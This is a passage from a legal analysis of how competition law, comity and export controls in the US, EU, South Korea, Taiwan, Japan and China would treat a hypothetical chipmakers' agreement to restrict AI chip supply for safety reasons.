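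The panel's finding concerned Japan's conduct and would not have given its chipmakers a compulsion defence. Under trade law, the panel had to decide whether the government had caused the restriction, whereas the defence depends on whether a company could have refused. An American court would have looked for severe penalties, which guidance does not carry. The European test is more favourable to companies because it includes irresistible pressure. But chipmakers would have needed objective evidence of that pressure, and officials often give guidance orally.

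Japan's own law was more lenient. In its 1984 judgment on the oil companies, the Japanese Supreme Court accepted that a price agreement can be lawful if companies make it in cooperation with lawful administrative guidance. This did not protect the oil companies, because they had gone beyond cooperating with the ministry and made their own agreement.

The US and Japanese governments had dealt with the antitrust risk more directly in 1981, when Japan agreed to limit its car exports to the United States. The US Attorney General wrote to Japan's ambassador that American courts would probably regard the limits as compelled if the Japanese government made them mandatory. This gave carmakers some assurance before they cut their exports. The letter was only an opinion and did not bind a court hearing a private claim, but chipmakers could sensibly request a similar one today.

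### Whose order each chipmaker would need

Since a government's permission gives companies so little protection abroad, governments could require the safety measures instead. Companies would then need no exemption to comply. The example agreement would need orders from at least five jurisdictions.

| Party | Main source of an order | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | The EU or the Netherlands | The Netherlands may not require a cartel |
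| TSMC | Taiwan | Factories in the United States, Japan and Germany |
| Samsung | South Korea | Factories in the United States and China |
| SK Hynix | South Korea | A memory factory in China |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Customers' factories abroad |
| Nvidia | United States | Foundries abroad make its chips |

The Thai precedent suggests that the order does not have to come from a company's home country. SAS Cargo was Scandinavian, but the flights left from Thailand. By that reasoning, an American order to cut output in Arizona could excuse TSMC under EU competition law. An American order to cut output in Taiwan would be a much less secure defence. Taiwan's competition authority would have little reason to accept it for factories in Taiwan, and European judges have not said whether an order excuses conduct outside the country that issued it.

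The US government could also threaten to bar a chipmaker from the American market unless it joined a safety agreement. The threat might count as irresistible pressure under the European test, since losing American customers would be ruinous for TSMC. But the test requires the authorities to impose the conduct unilaterally, and a company that had helped to design the agreement would struggle to show that they had.

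In the 2014 air cargo cases, which involved Japanese approval of air freight surcharges, the South Korean Supreme Court said that foreign law can limit the application of Korean competition law if a company cannot comply with both and the reasons for respecting the foreign law clearly outweigh the reasons for applying Korean law. Conduct does not automatically qualify because foreign law permits it. A Taiwanese order could therefore help TSMC in South Korea, but the courts would weigh it against the harm to Korean chip buyers. It is harder to predict how Japanese and Taiwanese courts would treat a foreign order.

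ASML has a different difficulty because of *CIF*. If the Netherlands ordered it to take part in clause D, the Dutch competition authority would have to disregard the order. The authority could not fine ASML for obeying the order before the authority's decision became final, but it could fine ASML for obeying it afterward. EU legislation would avoid the problem because it would also bind the member states, but it would take far longer to pass than the six months the cap is meant to last.

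An order would work best if it set the companies' obligations itself instead of telling them to make an agreement. In the vitamin C case, the American judges accepted a duty to coordinate even though the companies had worked out the prices themselves. The European courts are more demanding, as the Hong Kong ruling shows. If a government leaves the details to the companies, it becomes easier to dispute how much freedom they had.

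Clauses A and B are the easiest to replace. Each government could require suppliers to report suspicious orders to a public body, which would compare the reports and issue warnings. TSMC and Samsung would then not need to exchange anything. Governments could also write the location check into their product rules or export licences. The companies would be following similar laws, and each could still build a better check.

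For clause C, a law could forbid any supplier from selling advanced chips to a developer that had not passed an independent evaluation. Officials would decide which developers failed, and a rejected developer could challenge the decision in court. That answers the objection that six companies should not police an industry in which some of them have investments. The law would also bind suppliers that had not signed the example agreement, such as AMD and Micron, wherever it applied.

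A mandate would take longer than an agreement among companies, and one government could delay it. If Taiwan required evaluation and South Korea did not, developers would move their chip orders to Samsung. Voluntary cooperation would be faster, but it could include only measures that are lawful without a government order. For these firms, those are mostly careful versions of clauses A and B.

Clause D would require Taiwan and South Korea to limit production by their most valuable companies at the same time. Each would worry that the other was not enforcing its limit, and both would see Intel and Chinese foundries expand. A limit on exports would also create a legal risk for them, because it would fall under Article XI, as Japan's guidance did, unless a security exception applied. A limit on all production, wherever the chips were sold, would be harder to challenge as an export restriction,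 but it would leave Taiwanese and Korean buyers short of chips.

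## Comity between courts and competition authorities

A chipmaker that has a US exemption but no government order cannot use the compulsion defence. It can still ask a foreign court or authority to hold back out of comity, or respect for US laws and interests. In *Comity as Conflict*, Childress (2010) ranks comity among the most important and least understood doctrines that American courts use in international cases.

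Even when a country has jurisdiction over a foreign agreement, its courts or competition authority may decline to apply its law for reasons of comity. They look mainly at what the two states want, and can reasonably decide either way. Compulsion is a separate question, which depends on whether the company had a choice.

Lawyers call it negative comity when a court or authority holds back in deference to another country. Positive comity means that a country harmed by conduct abroad asks the authority there to act. If Samsung cut production in Texas and prices rose in Germany, for example, the European Commission could ask the US Justice Department to investigate. The OECD traces this idea to treaties decades older than the term, which negotiators seem to have coined for a 1991 US-European agreement.

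### The balancing test in American courts

The American test comes from *Timberlane* (1976). An American lumber company accused Bank of America and others of using the Honduran courts to paralyse its business in Honduras. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that American law should apply only if the conduct affected American trade and if American interests were strong enough, compared with those of other countries, to justify applying it. The court listed seven factors for comparing these interests, and the trial judge weighed them and dismissed the case in 1983.

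Another appeals court expanded the list to ten in *Mannington Mills* (1979). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit used this version in the vitamin C case:

- the degree of conflict with foreign law or policy
- the nationality of the parties
- the relative importance of the conduct in the United States and abroad
- whether a remedy is available abroad, or a case is already under way there
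- whether the defendants intended to harm American commerce, and whether the harm was foreseeable
- the possible effect on foreign relations
- whether a court order would force a party to break either country's law or put it under conflicting requirements
- whether the court can make its order effective
- whether Americans would accept a similar order from a foreign court
- whether a treaty covers the issue.

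Suppose South Korea authorised clause D (output cap), the United States did not, and an American cloud company sued Samsung in an American court. Samsung's nationality and its factories in Korea would favour restraint. So would the factor concerning whether the United States would accept a similar order from a foreign court, since Congress would be unlikely to welcome a Korean court overriding an American exemption. But the harm to American buyers would be large and foreseeable, and the authorisation would leave them without a remedy under Korea's cartel ban. The factors have no set weights, so two careful judges could reach opposite results.

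In *Hartford Fire*, nineteen state attorneys general accused London reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies, of agreeing to deny cover for certain American policies and so driving those policies off the market. The trial judge applied the *Timberlane* factors and dismissed the claims. The Ninth Circuit applied the same factors and reinstated them, because it thought only the conflict with British policy favoured declining jurisdiction.

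In 1993 the US Supreme Court allowed the case to continue by five votes to four. The British government had argued that Parliament closely regulated the London market and that the reinsurers' conduct was consistent with British law and policy. The majority found no true conflict, because British law did not require the conduct and the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws. A Korean authorisation of clause D would not create a true conflict either, because it would permit the clause without requiring it.

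Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, would have dismissed the claims using a balancing test from the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law*, an influential summary of American law. In *Conflict, Balancing of Interests, and the Exercise of Jurisdiction to Prescribe* (1995), Lowenfeld notes that the majority and the dissent both drew on the Restatement but reached very different conclusions. Lowenfeld was not neutral, since he had worked on the Restatement and for the reinsurers. In *Throwback Thursday* (2023), the law professor William Dodge shows that Scalia quoted the parts of the test that favored British jurisdiction and left out those that favored American jurisdiction, including the effects in the United States.

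### Whether anything is left to balance

Courts and scholars still disagree about how *Hartford Fire* affects the other comity factors. The Second Circuit treats a true conflict as necessary but not sufficient for dismissal, so a judge who finds one must still weigh the other factors. It also holds that a true conflict can exist even if foreign law lets companies choose how to comply.

Dodge thinks this misreads the case, which he would limit to conduct that a foreign state compels. A company would have to show that it probably faced severe sanctions at home and had tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. He points out that the Supreme Court called case-by-case balancing "too complex to prove workable" in *Empagran*, and that a new edition of the Restatement dropped the balancing test in 2018. His reading makes outcomes easier to predict, but it gives little weight to a foreign state's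 policy unless the state threatens penalties. The Supreme Court could have settled the matter in the vitamin C case, but in October 2022 it declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* (2022).

The dispute would matter to TSMC if Taiwan required chipmakers to agree on a production cut but set no serious penalty for refusing. The Second Circuit might dismiss an American claim, while a court that followed Dodge would probably let it continue. A company with only a foreign government's permission would lose under either reading.

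American officials can take more into account than the courts do. In their 2017 guidelines, the Department of Justice and the FTC agree that there is no conflict of laws if a company can obey both countries' laws, but they also consider what a foreign government encourages. In one of their examples, which is close to clause D, three governments urge their producers to cut output of a commodity together, but only one orders it. The agencies would accept a compulsion defence from that country's producers, and would still consider comity before suing the others. If they do sue, they regard the comity question as settled and expect judges to defer to them.

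### Little room for comity in the EU courts

In *Wood Pulp*, some Canadian producers argued that the Commission had infringed Canada's sovereignty and breached comity by making lower fines conditional on promises about their future conduct. The European Court of Justice rejected the comity argument in one sentence, saying that it amounted to denying the Community's jurisdiction, which the court had already upheld.

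The American producers argued that a state must use its powers with moderation when a company faces contradictory orders from two states. The court did not decide whether international law contains such a rule, because the producers faced no contradictory orders. It mentioned that the US authorities had raised no objection when the Commission consulted them. A formal protest from the US government might therefore get more attention, but an exemption would still only permit the conduct, not require it.

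The EU courts also rejected similar arguments in *Gencor* and the air cargo cases. Comity in the EU is therefore mostly a matter for the Commission, which can choose its cases. ASML could ask the Commission not to pursue a case on grounds of comity, but if the Commission fined it anyway, ASML would be unlikely to get the fine annulled on those grounds.

The European Commission has considered a plea based on an exemption from American antitrust law. Six US producers of soda ash, a raw material for glass, sold abroad through a joint company, Ansac, which had the exemption as an export association. In 1988 Ansac asked the Commission to approve its plans for Europe. It argued that the producers could enter the market, where the Belgian company Solvay had almost 60 percent of sales, only by acting together. It also argued that their natural soda ash was better for the environment than the European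 kind.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 19 December 1990* (1991) refused the exemption. The Commission did not dispute the environmental benefit, but it found that the producers could deliver the same soda ash while competing with each other. Chipmakers can expect the same question about clause B (location standard), namely why all six firms have to promise to use a location check if it makes chips safer.

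### Agreements between the authorities

Under their 1991 agreement, the United States and the European Communities (now the EU) each take the other's important interests into account when enforcing competition law, and each may ask the other to act, as Global Competition Review explains. A second agreement followed in 1998. According to the FTC's *United States and European Communities Agreement on "Positive Comity" in Antitrust Enforcement*, an authority that has asked the other side to act will normally suspend its own case if all of these conditions hold:

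- The conduct does not directly and substantially harm consumers in its territory, or it takes place mainly in the other side's territory and is aimed mainly there.
- The other authority can investigate the harm fully and is likely to remedy it.
- The other authority promises enough resources, regular updates and its best efforts to finish or start proceedings within six months, unless the two agree on another period.

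An authority that meets these conditions but prefers to continue only has to give its reasons.

A US exemption would make this agreement less useful to the chipmakers, because the agreement covers only conduct that is illegal where it takes place. If Congress exempted a production cut at TSMC's factory in Arizona, the Justice Department would have no violation to pursue. The Commission could not expect an American remedy and would have more reason to bring its own case.

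Referrals can also take much longer than a six-month cap would last. In 1997 the Justice Department asked the Commission to investigate whether European airlines that owned the booking system Amadeus were putting the American system Sabre at a disadvantage. The Commission closed the case in 2000, after Air France promised Sabre equal treatment.

Other pairs of authorities have similar arrangements.

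| Parties | Instrument | Main commitment |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Japan | 1999 agreement | Consider each other's important interests and requests to act |
| EU and Japan | 2003 agreement | Consider each other's important interests and requests to act |
| EU and South Korea | 2009 agreement | Consider each other's important interests and requests to act |
| United States and South Korea | Competition chapter of a trade agreement in force since 2012, and a 2015 memorandum between authorities | Cooperate and consult; the memorandum is not legally binding |
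| Japan and Taiwan | 2015 memorandum between the bodies that manage their unofficial relations | Cooperate on applying competition law |

Taiwan appears to have no comparable agreement with the United States or the EU, neither of which has diplomatic relations with it. Its officials meet their counterparts at the OECD, and the United States could send a request through the American Institute in Taiwan, which manages unofficial relations. But formal links are weakest with Taiwan, where TSMC would make most of the cuts under clause D.

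None of these instruments binds private claimants or requires an authority to drop a case because another country has exempted the conduct. The 1998 agreement does not change existing law on either side. Its definition of competition authorities covers only the Commission, the Justice Department and the FTC, so it does not bind the Dutch authority or California's attorney general.

### How Brussels and Seoul might respond to a US exemption

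The Commission could decline to act against the example agreement. It may reject a complaint that lacks sufficient EU interest, although the complainant can challenge the rejection in court.

The European Commission has also made some allowance for American security before. In 1997 the FTC let Boeing buy its rival McDonnell Douglas, but the Commission considered blocking the deal. The US government warned that a ban could harm American defence interests. The Commission took this into account as far as European law allowed, and limited its action to civil aircraft. It approved the merger only after Boeing made concessions, including a promise not to enforce exclusive supply deals with three American airlines.

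Clause A (order reports) could get similar treatment if the reports helped to catch smugglers and contained little commercial information. To treat clause D the same way, the Commission would have to let European buyers go short of chips because Congress had accepted shortages for Americans. It could not separate a civil part from a military part, as it did with aircraft, because the same processors have both civil and military uses.

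The Korea Fair Trade Commission can also choose what to investigate, but a victim can ask the Constitutional Court to review a decision to drop a case. South Korea depends on the United States for its defence, so a request from the US government would carry political weight. The commission would also know that South Korean chip designers need Samsung's and TSMC's factories.

One case suggests that American approval would not be decisive. In 2016 the Korean authority fined the American chip designer Qualcomm about 1.03 trillion won over how it licensed its patents and sold its chips. An American appeals court rejected the FTC's case about similar practices in 2020, but Korea's Supreme Court upheld the fine in 2023. Like the chipmakers, Qualcomm could have obeyed both countries' laws.

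A customer could sue even if both authorities held back. A German cloud company could sue ASML in the Netherlands, for example, and EU rules do not let a Dutch judge turn away a claim against a Dutch company merely because an American court seems better placed to hear it. In South Korea, a company that suffers an unjustified refusal to deal can claim damages and, since the end of 2021, can also ask a court to stop the refusal. Such an order would help a developer that lost its chips under clause C (refusal to supply).

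### Could comity replace new law?

The argument that a US exemption and foreign restraint are enough, without years of legislation, depends on four premises, each open to an objection.

1. **Foreign authorities are free to hold back.** This is largely true, but they are also free to change their minds. The Commission can generally impose a fine up to five years after an infringement ends, so a new commissioner could pursue an agreement that the previous one had tolerated.
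2. **They would want to hold back, because their citizens also benefit from safer AI.** Their citizens would share the benefit, but their chip buyers would also pay for it, under conditions set in Washington. An authority that doubted the benefit, or thought the chipmakers could achieve it while competing, would have no reason to defer.
3. **If the authorities hold back, the companies face little risk.** This overlooks private claims, which neither the US exemption nor an authority's silence would block in a foreign court.
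4. **The companies would trust this restraint enough to sign.** They would need confidence in at least five jurisdictions before they acted, while authorities usually consider comity only once they have a case in front of them. The companies' lawyers could ask for informal assurances, but an assurance from Brussels would not protect Samsung in Seoul.

The argument is most convincing for clause A, if the reports contain only a suspicious buyer's name and the grounds for suspicion. Few customers could show a loss from such a report, and the authorities could jointly announce in advance that they did not intend to take action over these exchanges. With clauses C and D, the companies would be asking each authority to overlook serious harm to buyers in its own country.

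## Duties to supply and duties to refuse that conflict across borders

A company's plea for comity is strongest when it faces a true conflict, meaning that it cannot obey one country's law without breaking another's. Several governments tell chipmakers whom not to supply, and China sometimes insists that they supply, but most of these cases are only differences in strictness. If the Netherlands allows ASML to sell a machine to a Chinese factory and the United States forbids the sale, ASML can obey both countries by not selling, though it loses the revenue.

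Two laws truly conflict only when one requires a chipmaker to supply a customer and the other forbids it. Even then, the chipmaker may be able to avoid breaking either law if it can get a licence from the country with the ban, or if the law that requires supply accepts a foreign ban as an excuse.

### How US export controls reach chips made abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. Its power extends to chips that never enter the United States because of the foreign direct product rule, which subjects a foreign-made product to American law if its production relied on certain American technology. For an AI chip made in Taiwan, the bureau asks roughly three things:

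- whether the chip is powerful enough to be on the control list
- whether its production used listed American technology or software, or equipment based on them
- whether it is going to a destination, customer or use that requires a licence.

Leading-edge foundries all use American machines, so practically every advanced chip from TSMC or Samsung meets the condition about technology.

The rules on what needs a licence and who can get one change often. In January 2026 the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for some fairly advanced chips bound for China, such as Nvidia's H200, and began to review applications case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). The notice in the Federal Register (2026) required exporters to certify that the United States had enough of the product, that production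 for China would not take foundry capacity from American buyers, and that the chip would undergo independent testing in the United States. Like clause C (refusal to supply), this policy made supply depend on a test, but the test measured the chip's performance rather than the safety of the buyer's AI.

Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, argue that American export controls serve industrial policy and trade bargaining as well as security, and point out that President Trump wanted a 25 percent fee on H200 sales to China. A foreign court asked to respect an American restriction could reasonably ask which of these purposes the restriction served.

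The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It deals partly with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it.

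The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them to China. American companies in those countries are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so the details could still change.

### The foundry rule and the paused shipments

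The November rule also closed one way Chinese companies had been getting their own AI chips made abroad. In late 2024 a research firm found a chip made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lawyers call the foundry rule.

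Under this rule, the bureau presumes that an advanced processor is an AI chip for data centres, which needs a licence to go to China. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* lists three ways a company could originally overcome the presumption. The chip's designer could be on an American list of approved or authorised companies. The foundry could package the chip itself outside China and other restricted countries, and attest to what the chip can do. Or an approved packaging company could package it. The November rule narrowed these options for designers that are in China or have a Chinese parent company.

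TSMC reacted within a day, ordering a halt to affected Chinese orders on manufacturing processes of 16 nanometres and below, which fast processors need, unless the customers obtain American licences. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. TSMC publicly confirmed only that it would comply with the new rules. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Samsung also paused some shipments. The report names Baidu's chip business and ByteDance as Samsung customers but does not establish how many shipments stopped. Some smartphone chips may also need licences, because their makers can no longer avoid the requirement by showing that the chips are not for AI.

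US and Taiwanese rules on supplying Chinese chip designers differ only in strictness. No Taiwanese law obliges TSMC to make chips for these designers, and Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on an export control list in June 2025. No South Korean law obliges Samsung to supply them either. A true conflict could arise only with Chinese law.

TSMC also began to look more closely at customers' owners, packaging companies and shipping routes, including orders placed through intermediaries in other countries. It is collecting much of the information that the parties would exchange under clause A (order reports). But the rule requiring each foundry to check its own customers does not require it to share the results with competitors.

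### Dutch licences and the MATCH Act

EU law requires licences for exporting listed goods that have both civilian and military uses, and member states can add their own controls for public security. A licence permits a company to export but does not oblige it to. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. Since September 2023 it has also required licences for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print with a longer wavelength. A year later it extended the requirement to two older models.

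American pressure strongly influenced the Dutch controls, and Calcara and Meyers trace that pressure through the first Trump administration and the Biden administration. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024)). But it exempted tools shipped from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls.

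Members of Congress want to make that exemption temporary. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in April 2026, would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to anywhere in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It would also cut off every factory of five Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC, from foreign equipment, servicing and technical support, according to a summary by one of its sponsors (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). Allied governments would have 150 days to show progress towards adopting matching controls. If they failed, the Commerce Department would apply its own controls to their companies.

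ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the United States could claim control over ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines because they all depend to some degree on American technology. If the companies continued to service forbidden machines, the United States could fine them, seize assets or cut them off from American technology.

The MATCH Act is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026), and supporters have since tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. On December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip export bills to the defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). But Senator Ruben Gallego thinks the MATCH Act is too broad as drafted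 and may have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, responded to a US bill that would curb ASML's sales by telling parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). His government is willing to cooperate with Washington, and in June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains (Martindale, 2026, *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*). ASML has more immediate worries, since China provides about a fifth of its revenue and the bill could stop it from supplying spare parts for machines it has already delivered (凤凰网, 2026, *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML*).

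Legally, the American and Dutch rules would still differ only in strictness, because ASML could obey the MATCH Act without breaching Dutch export law. Its service contracts could complicate this. If ASML stopped maintaining a Chinese customer's machines, the customer could sue for damages, which ASML could pay while still obeying the American ban. But a court might instead order ASML to maintain the machines, which the ban would prohibit.

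In 1982, a Dutch court ordered a company to supply goods despite a US embargo. The Reagan administration had extended its embargo on Soviet oil and gas equipment to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, so Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, refused to deliver seismic sensors that a French buyer had ordered for the Soviet Union. A judge in The Hague held that international law gave the United States no jurisdiction to forbid the sale, and ordered Sensor to deliver. Sensor could then not obey the court without violating the embargo. ASML has no American parent, so it could argue that the US claim to jurisdiction over its sales is even weaker. The US government would answer that ASML's machines contain American technology, including EUV light sources from a subsidiary in California.

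### When competition law requires supply

A refusal to sell can be an abuse if the seller is dominant, as ASML is in EUV machines. EU courts rarely force a company to share something it built for its own use. In *Bronner* (1998), a newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network, and the Court of Justice required the publisher to show that it could not compete without the network. A company that already sells its product to everyone will find it harder to justify refusing one customer.

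Safety can justify a refusal to supply. In a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the Court of Justice accepted that a dominant company may refuse to make its platform work with another company's app if doing so would compromise the platform's security. Under clause C, however, the danger would come from what a customer might later do with a chip, not from damage to the supplier's own product.

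American law is more relaxed and generally lets a company acting alone choose its customers. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court was very reluctant to make even a monopolist deal with its rivals. If Nvidia alone refused to supply an untested developer, it probably wouldn't break American antitrust law but might break European law. It could obey both by supplying the developer, so the laws again differ in strictness but don't conflict.

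China's Anti-Monopoly Law applies to conduct abroad that restricts competition in China. It prohibits competitors from limiting output or jointly boycotting another company, and prohibits a dominant company from refusing to trade without a valid reason. The fine for either offence is 1 to 10 percent of the previous year's sales. Under Chinese rules, events beyond a company's control are a valid reason to refuse, and a company could argue that an American ban is one. It would face a true conflict only if the Chinese authority rejected that argument.

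The law also exempts agreements that serve the public interest, for example in environmental protection or disaster relief, if they leave enough competition and consumers share the benefit. AI safety might qualify in principle, but the Chinese authority is unlikely to exempt foreign suppliers that jointly cut off Chinese developers.

### Nvidia's promise to supply China

In 2020 Nvidia bought Mellanox, an Israeli company whose equipment connects the processors in a data centre, for about $7 billion. China's State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces the Anti-Monopoly Law, approved the purchase on several conditions. Nvidia had to keep supplying its graphics processors and Mellanox's equipment to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. It could not force customers to buy the two together, and had to ensure both worked with other companies' products. Nvidia could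 ask the authority to lift the conditions after six years.

Two years after the purchase, the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. Nvidia designed weaker chips for Chinese buyers, and the US government later restricted several of those too. In September 2025 the Chinese authority announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated both the Anti-Monopoly Law and the Mellanox conditions, and said it would investigate further. It did not say what Nvidia had done wrong, though a breach of the duty to supply is an obvious possibility.

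If the finding was about supply, this case is the closest the chip industry has come to a true conflict. When the United States refused a licence for a chip covered by the conditions, Nvidia could not satisfy both governments. The authority could avoid the conflict by reading the conditions to require only that Nvidia treat Chinese customers fairly when selling whatever it could lawfully export.

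China may have pursued the case partly for leverage in trade negotiations. In November 2025 the White House announced that China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce. Calcara and Meyers also note that in 2025 Beijing told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, which is hard to reconcile with a complaint that Nvidia sold China too few. A supplier still cannot safely ignore China's supply conditions, because China can revive a case when relations worsen. It imposed similar conditions when AMD bought the chip designer Xilinx in 2022.

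### Laws against obeying foreign restrictions

China has other rules that can penalise a company for following a foreign government's restrictions:

- The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids anyone to carry out, or help to carry out, a foreign state's discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens or organisations. Victims can sue for damages and ask a court to stop the conduct.
- The commerce ministry's blocking rules, also from 2021, let it forbid compliance with foreign laws that improperly stop Chinese companies from trading with a third country. They are aimed at cases such as American sanctions on trade with Iran.
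- Under the unreliable entity list of 2020, the ministry can restrict the trade and investment of foreign companies that break off normal dealings with Chinese companies or discriminate against them.

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law matters most for TSMC. A Chinese court would have to decide whether an American export control is a "discriminatory" measure against Chinese organisations. The United States could argue that a rule is neutral if it depends only on a chip's speed. That argument is harder to make for the November change to the foundry rule, which depends on where the designer or its parent company is based. If a Chinese court found the change discriminatory, TSMC would face a true conflict over every unlicensed order that the rule covers. TSMC has a factory in Nanjing, so a Chinese judgment against it would be easy to enforce.

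On November 17, Chinese officials called the new rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same day (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Neither the officials nor the ministry named a law they would use.

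China can retaliate without involving the companies. In September 2025 the United States extended its export controls to companies majority-owned by a listed firm. China responded by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, and both governments then suspended their measures for a year. The American suspension now runs until January 10, 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)).

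The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with the foreign laws it lists and lets them recover losses from anyone who harms them by applying those laws. It lists American sanctions on Cuba and Iran but no chip controls, so ASML can follow American chip controls without breaching the statute. If Congress passed the MATCH Act, the Commission could add it to the list unless the European Parliament or the member states objected.

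ASML would then be under an American order to stop servicing certain machines and a European order not to stop because of the American one. It could ask the Commission for permission to comply with the American law if not complying would seriously harm the company. It could also end a contract for an unrelated commercial reason. In *Bank Melli Iran* (2021), however, the Court of Justice held that a company may have to prove its real reason in court if evidence suggests it was following a listed law.

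### Why a government ban differs from a private agreement

Competition law governs companies' own choices, so it treats an agreement among suppliers to refuse sales differently from a government export ban, even though a developer that cannot buy chips suffers the same loss either way. Suppliers that agree to refuse have restricted competition themselves and have to justify it. Under an export ban, the companies have no decision to coordinate, and a developer has to challenge the government in court or persuade it to grant a licence. The ban may still not excuse the companies in another country, where they would have to rely on the compulsion defence.

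In November, TSMC and Samsung, which compete for the same customers, reportedly stopped supplying some Chinese companies in the same week. In an unregulated market, a competition authority would want to know whether they had talked. A rule that took effect on November 19 explains the timing, but it would not explain an agreement between them to refuse orders that the rule allows, such as orders for chips made on older processes. Each foundry can decide alone to be more cautious than the law requires, but agreeing with the other on how cautious to be would risk breaking competition law.

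Public rules are not always more carefully considered than private ones. For example, the US Bureau of Industry and Security can issue export rules without first asking for public comment, and US courts have limited power to review them.

### Three developers that refuse evaluation

Suppose a Chinese, a European and an American AI developer each design a processor and ask TSMC to make it. All three refuse independent safety evaluation, so TSMC turns them away under clause C. The Chinese developer might then go to SMIC, and the other two to Intel, which has not signed the agreement. ASML withholds machines and servicing from any foundry that takes their orders.

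| Refusal | Laws that require it | Laws that allow it | Laws that forbid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC refuses the Chinese developer an advanced chip that has no US licence | US export controls | Taiwanese law, if TSMC is only obeying those controls | Perhaps China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law |
| TSMC refuses the Chinese developer a chip that it could lawfully supply | None | Perhaps the July 2026 US bill, if passed | Chinese and Taiwanese competition law |
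| TSMC refuses the European developer | None | Perhaps the July 2026 US bill, if passed | Taiwanese and probably EU competition law |
| TSMC refuses the American developer | None | Perhaps the July 2026 US bill, if passed | Taiwanese competition law, and US antitrust law unless an exemption applies |
| ASML refuses SMIC an EUV machine | Dutch export controls | EU competition law | Perhaps Chinese law |
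| ASML refuses SMIC servicing that the Netherlands permits | None at present; the MATCH Act could require it | EU competition law, if the refusal does not affect competition in the EU | Chinese competition law |
| ASML refuses Intel | None | Perhaps the July 2026 US bill, if passed | EU competition law, and US antitrust law unless an exemption applies |

Without a licence, TSMC would have to refuse to supply the chip to the Chinese developer, even if the developer passed every safety test and even if clause C did not exist. TSMC's best defence in China would be that it was obeying American law under threat of penalties, though Chinese counter-sanctions law is meant to discourage such compliance. Citing clause C as well would weaken the defence, because it would suggest that TSMC also had its own reasons for refusing.

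A US licence would remove the true conflict. American law would permit the sale but not require it, and Chinese and Taiwanese competition law would forbid TSMC from joining Samsung in refusing it. TSMC could obey all three countries' laws by withdrawing from clause C and making the chip.

No law requires TSMC to turn away the European developer if the developer has no Chinese parent and no other export restriction applies. EU competition law would probably apply to a refusal, because it would keep a European company's product off the market. The American developer is in a similar position, except that Congress could exempt the refusal from American antitrust law. Taiwanese law would still prohibit TSMC from agreeing with Samsung to reject an order in Taiwan. TSMC could again comply with every country's laws by accepting the order.

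ASML's position depends more on which machine is involved. The Netherlands already forbids it to sell SMIC an EUV machine, so a Chinese authority would struggle to call that refusal unjustified. ASML may still service some older machines, and if it stopped because of clause C, the authority could object that no government had required it to stop. EU competition law might not apply to that refusal, because it covers agreements about exports only if they affect competition inside the EU. It would be much more likely to apply to a refusal to supply Intel, which runs factories in Ireland and competes for European customers.

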